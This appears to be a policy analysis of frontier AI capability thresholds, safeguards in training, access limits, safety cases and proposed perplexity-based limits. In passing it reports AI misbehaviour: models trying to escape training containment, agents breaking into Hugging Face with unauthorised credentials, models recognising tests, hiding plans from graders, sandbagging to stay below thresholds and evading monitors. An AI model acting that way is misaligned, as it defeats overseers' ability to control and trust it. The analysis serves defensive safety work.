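A and B each earn more by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry and earn 40 when they could have earned 50. A rule that binds both fixes this. A rule that binds only A still helps somewhat, because one release is hurried instead of two, but A's earnings fall to 25, which gives it a strong reason to abandon the rule. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it dropped its pledge to pause.

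Zwetsloot and Dafoe say a shared rule needs a common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the lines, technical means of checking them, and the political power to punish anyone who crosses them. AI developers largely lacked these in late 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic define dangerous acceleration of AI research differently, the laws in Europe and California leave companies to set their own levels, and the White House Accord is voluntary.

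Even without a shared rule, the companies came to handle their best cyber models in similar ways, which is modest evidence that norms can spread between competitors. But they also competed over how restrictive to be. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* presented OpenAI's programme as a more open challenge to the tightly restricted Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6-Cyber arrived only days after OpenAI said it was delaying Astra. The release complied with OpenAI's own framework because the company had rated the new model High, not Critical. The threshold therefore held back Astra but did not stop OpenAI from releasing another model to compete.

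The opposite worry, that a cautious company falls behind its competitors, is equally hard to test. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted only weeks, and there is no good evidence that they led a competitor to speed up or drove away many customers. A year-long pause would be a much more serious test.

A threshold could even make a race worse by publicizing what the winner would gain. When Anthropic announced Glasswing, it argued that the new cyber abilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead" in AI. A rival government could read the same announcement and conclude that it must catch up. Whether any government did so is conjecture, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe described the underlying danger in 2019. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, countries have more reason to break into each other's networks before a crisis begins.

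### Stronger outside institutions

Thresholds might also help outside evaluators and regulators grow, because somebody has to check whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards work. Their growth helps with structural risk only if they gain skills and authority that last beyond one model and don't depend on the developer's goodwill. OpenAI's embedded assessors, who work under short agreements with the company, don't yet meet that condition.

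Governments have become more involved. The US government used export controls to suspend all access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It also helps review every application for Anthropic's highest level of access. These measures give it real power over a developer, but mostly power to decide who gets a model. A government can use that power without being able to test the model itself, and may use it to favour its own agencies or allies.

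Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best place for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. In October it still ran its own access programme and could narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it saw a breach of its policies.

Public agencies show some sign of growing skill. ENISA and CERT-EU, which handles cybersecurity for EU institutions, used several frontier models to help review 27 software projects. Software maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them as genuine. The agencies were learning a useful skill, examining software with AI, but a regulator also needs to examine the AI itself. They also relied on access from the companies that a regulator would have to oversee.

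## Choosing how to close the gaps

A rough calculation shows why it matters which gap a developer closes first. Suppose a threshold protects people only through safeguards. The threshold has to fire in time, the safeguards have to cover the place where the threat arises, and they have to work there. The chance that all of this happens is

protection = P(fires) × P(covers) × P(works)

The figures in this table are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

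| Threat | Fires in time | Covers the place | Works there | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outside misuser | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| A model in internal research | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.13 |
| The same model, with wider coverage | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.57 |
| The same model, with better safeguards | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.17 |

Even perfect safeguards would raise protection against the model in internal research only to 0.18, because most of the time they aren't running where the model is. Extending the existing, imperfect safeguards gives about three times as much protection. If the costs are similar, a developer should start by raising the smallest factor.

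Each probability is conditional on the ones before it. The 0.7 applies only where the safeguards already run, and a monitor built for customer conversations may do worse in a research cluster. If it worked only half the time there, wider coverage would still raise protection to about 0.41. A model that hides its abilities to stay below the threshold may also be unusually good at evading safeguards, so estimates based on models that don't hide their abilities could be too high for every factor.

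The calculation also assumes a single attempt. If the safeguards cover the model and it makes five independent attempts, safeguards that work 70% of the time stop all five only 17% of the time. At 95%, they stop all five 77% of the time. Repeated attempts therefore make effectiveness much more important once coverage is good. The formula leaves out delay, which can protect people even when every safeguard would have failed.

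Developers and researchers have proposed four main remedies, which address different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | What it mainly fixes | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending safeguards to training and internal use | Poor coverage | Computing power and research time | Abuse by company leaders; models that evade monitors |
| Setting thresholds for misalignment or access | Thresholds that measure the wrong thing | Less useful agents | Access that a model obtains for itself |
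| Requiring safety cases before training continues | Dependence on one capability test | Staff time and slower releases | The developer's judgement of its own case |
| Sharing limits on general capability | Safeguards that fall behind; racing | Slower progress on useful abilities | Comparison, enforcement and gains from reasoning |

### Extending safeguards to training and internal use

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Sandboxes restrict what a model can do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out or to contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

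Isolation is harder to maintain once staff start using a model for practical work. At that stage, OpenAI lets employees give the model access to more of the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. The company then relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring. This trade is uncomfortable because alignment is much harder to test than a network barrier.

OpenAI has also built a "control room" that can stop further output from a research model within 35 seconds of a command. This shutoff is part of the system that runs the models, so researchers don't have to build one for each experiment. But somebody still has to decide to use it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the September incident, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after it arrived. The run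 still continued for more than two hours.

The main drawbacks are the time and computing power required. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security took substantial engineering work and significantly delayed frontier research. Much of that work went into rebuilding research environments, so a developer that planned for it from the start might face less work and shorter delays.

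This remedy has the strongest case for coming first, because it raises the smallest factor in the calculation and uses tools that developers already have. The UK's AI Security Institute also sees a need for it. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. But the institute wants to help industry agree on best practice, not to impose requirements, so a developer that finds the cost too high can still decline.

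OpenAI also expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. That would make wide coverage cheaper, but protection would then depend on whether the defending models are trustworthy. A defending model may share the faults of the model it guards against if both come from the same company.

### Setting thresholds for misalignment or access

A developer could set a threshold for misaligned behaviour, such as how often a model breaks a restriction in tests. This measures the danger more directly than a biology score does, but the result means little if the model recognises the tests. OpenAI's training guidelines, published in September, partly address this. They call for developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set "blocking thresholds" for it, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A developer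 could use such a threshold to decide when to stop trusting its other alignment results, though it would miss a model that recognised a test without showing it.

Developers can measure an AI system's access more easily than its motives. Stix and colleagues do not discuss capability thresholds, but a developer could use their questions about a system's setting, tools and permissions to set a threshold based on access. For example, any agent that could both edit the code for a training run and send data outside the company might need a person to approve each change. This rule would apply even if the agent did badly on a cyber test.

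The developer grants the permissions, so it can check them in its own records and doesn't have to rely on the model trying its best in a test. Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the permissions its task requires, a long-established security principle called least privilege. They also suggest reviewing whether a system will be used in a high-stakes setting, such as AI research, military use or critical infrastructure. Such a review would cover a developer's own research cluster even if no one had shown that the model was dangerously capable.

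Restricting access also helps with failures unrelated to misalignment, because an agent needs permission to delete a database whether it does so by mistake or on purpose. Stix and colleagues think that "pure malfunctions" could cause loss of control even if researchers solved alignment.

But the official record of permissions can be wrong. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used credentials that nobody had given them. So a developer has to test what an agent can actually reach, which involves some of the same difficulties as testing its abilities.

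Tight permissions also make agents less useful. A programmer who has to approve every command may prefer to work without the agent, or may start approving commands without reading them. Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic pressure to give AI systems more access. They think that unless people manage this pressure well, society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough access and ability to cause loss of control if something goes wrong. A fixed access threshold could slow the growth in access, but only if the developer doesn't raise the threshold whenever a competitor offers a more capable agent.

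### Requiring a safety case before training continues

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to the context in which a developer deploys the system. An argument that a model is safe inside a sealed environment provides little evidence that the same model is safe with access to the company's Slack messages.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, extends the idea from deployment to training. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. Training a frontier model would be enough to trigger the requirement, so a poor result on a cyber test would not exempt the developer.

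The Indian Express lists several measures that OpenAI thinks such a case should include:

- Developers should clean up training tasks and penalise models that exploit flaws in them, so that training doesn't reward cheating.
- Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise, training might teach the model to hide a bad plan instead of abandoning it.
- Developers should attack their own containment with checkpoints from frontier training runs. An earlier version of the model in training is probably the closest available imitation of the attacker they need to stop.
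- They should keep records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can later alter, and monitoring should automatically pause a run before it leads to harm.

A good safety case also includes the conditions that would prove it wrong. OpenAI's September pause shows the benefit, because it came after the safety case's assumption about internet access failed. A capability threshold would not have given OpenAI the same reason to stop, because the model's measured abilities had not changed.

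OpenAI admits that it does not yet have full safety cases of the kind it wants. It calls them an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity. Unlike an aircraft, a model in training may gain new abilities while engineers are writing the argument for its safety, so its developer has to keep checking whether that argument still holds.

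The September guidelines cover only RL training, which leaves out earlier training and both internal and external deployment. OpenAI's November post says that the company has since introduced safety cases and requires stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, and that this slows its releases. But the developer still judges its own case, and a company in a hurry could accept a weak one. Safety cases therefore work better alongside firm thresholds, so that the developer must stop when it reaches a threshold and can start again only after showing what the safety case requires.

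### Sharing limits on general capability

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a more ambitious remedy in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. He argues that developers should agree to limit their models' capabilities until researchers can understand and monitor them better, and he would base the limits partly on perplexity.

To calculate this measure of how well a model predicts text, developers have the model read a passage one token at a time and assign a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens, then

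log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

A lower score means better predictions. The score for OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and a later model with a score of about 0.76 began producing important mathematical results. If these scores are natural logarithms of perplexity, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

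Pachocki points out that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. He expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, and says developers may not be testing for them today. A biology or cyber threshold cannot cover an ability that nobody has thought to measure, but a limit on general capability might still apply. Developers would also find it hard to avoid such a limit by removing one dangerous subject from the training data.

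Another advantage of perplexity over thresholds for AI research is that developers can measure it the same way whether people or AI systems designed the model, so they don't have to estimate how much of the work was automated. Pachocki thinks that as soon as 2027, AI could produce a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. He doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

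On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared standards based on two principles. People Matters reports that the first would limit how far superintelligence may surpass human abilities, and those limits would change as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second would require developers to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

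OpenAI wants the first threshold to focus on monitorability because models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. Starting there also makes practical sense. Pachocki expects models to recognise tests and training more often and today's main methods of checking alignment to become less reliable. Developers would then depend more on watching what a model thinks and does. If they lost that ability too, they could not tell whether their other safeguards were working. Pachocki gives a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as an example of progress that would justify going past the first limit.

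Alignment might not be enough either. According to A News, Altman and Brockman warned that people could struggle to control a system that far exceeded their understanding, even if it were designed to follow their intentions.

### Problems with perplexity

Perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total log probability of −80. One model divides the passage into 100 tokens and scores 0.80, while the other divides it into 80 and scores 1.00. The second looks less capable only because its tokens are longer. Measuring the score per character would fix this, but companies also train on different data and test on different text. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, and InfoCom reports that outsiders cannot verify them.

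PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also thinks scores from different laboratories can't be compared directly. Google DeepMind researchers add that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

The score also doesn't reflect improvements from reasoning, as Pachocki acknowledges. A model that reasons step by step can solve much harder problems without predicting text any better. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although they are almost three years apart. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed most of the progress OpenAI made in that time. thezvi still thinks the measure is useful, and Pachocki proposed combining it with others.

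Nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could achieve, because some text is impossible to predict. Pachocki expects that as models approach this floor, smaller improvements in perplexity will bring larger gains in intelligence. Evenly spaced perplexity limits could then allow increasingly large jumps in ability when caution matters most.

The proposal leaves out details needed to enforce it. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Pachocki did not specify the monitoring milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. He also did not set a first limit or a date.

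### Abilities that come from outside the model

A better measure of the model would solve only part of the problem. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that rules based on a model's own abilities become less effective as more ability comes from outside the model. (Altman is Dan Altman of Google DeepMind, where most of the authors work.) They wrote in June, before Pachocki made his proposal, but their argument applies directly to it.

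A model can do more if it has more computing power while it answers. In one reported case, a method of this kind let a small Qwen model with published weights perform about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini on a high reasoning setting. Tools can have a similar effect. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day flaw. A government could also give a model secret data that the developer never had and so could not use in its tests.

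A further difficulty is that many AI systems interacting can develop what Goemans and colleagues call a "collective capability", which nobody can predict from the model alone. The agents that exchanged messages before the break-in at Hugging Face are a small example. A test of one agent would not have measured what hundreds could do together.

Developers can adapt their tests to some extent by measuring what someone with particular resources could get a model to do in a given time, rather than the absolute limit of its ability. For misalignment, the equivalent test would measure what a group of agents could do with the tools, computing power and time that the company gives them. Permissions and monitoring also work better for this problem than a perplexity limit does, because they apply to the system that is running.

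Goemans and colleagues want to keep rules for the model alongside rules for the systems built on it, the organisations that provide it, the interactions between agents and the cloud services that run them. Rules for organisations matter most for developer-directed threats. The four remedies largely rely on the developer to apply the safeguards, record the permissions, write the safety case or report the score honestly. An outside body with power over the developer could check whether it had done so, although Goemans and colleagues concede that these approaches face practical, legal and technical obstacles.

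### Which remedies reduce structural risk

Extending safeguards and writing safety cases do almost nothing about structural risk if only one company does them. Access reviews can help with one kind of structural risk, because in the reviews Stix and colleagues propose, developers would consider whether a failure could spread through connected systems. But these reviews do not stop companies from racing each other.

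Shared limits could ease a race because they would slow competitors too. OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let a developer be careful without falling behind. The argument is sound, but it depends on competitors complying. InfoCom reports that OpenAI left open how to enforce the limits and what role governments should have. An agreement between competitors can also create antitrust problems. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) offers advice on these.

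A law could deal with both problems. On the same day as OpenAI's second proposal, Anthropic's Dario Amodei set out five principles for American legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out mandatory tests. The law would also require risk assessments that cover training and internal use, and would give evaluators access like that of employees. A model's training or deployment could be blocked if its abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. This goes further than the international standards OpenAI proposed in September, which would not automatically require reviews before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

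Amodei also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve future models. If a company takes six months to build each model and relies on the latest one to build the next, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to about nine months. If automation cut the work to two months, the same wait would lengthen the cycle to five, so the rule would slow development proportionally more as AI sped it up. But people could continue the research with older models, and staff could still use the new one for other purposes during the wait.

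Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days. It has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by then. Anthropic denied that an incident had caused the delay. This is evidence that a leading developer will accept some delay voluntarily, but Amodei argues that the public could be in danger if a single company breaks its voluntary commitments.

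An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei therefore wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead. If the controls work, they could provide more time, though they could also make the race between the two countries worse.

Others want a firmer limit. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Democratic congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei considers a pause or ban infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. A ban would do more to curb racing if every major country enforced it, but its supporters would still have to define "too powerful" and would face the same measurement problems as Pachocki.

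Even a well-enforced limit would not prevent people from gradually losing influence as AI replaces their work, because companies could keep replacing workers with models already below the limit.
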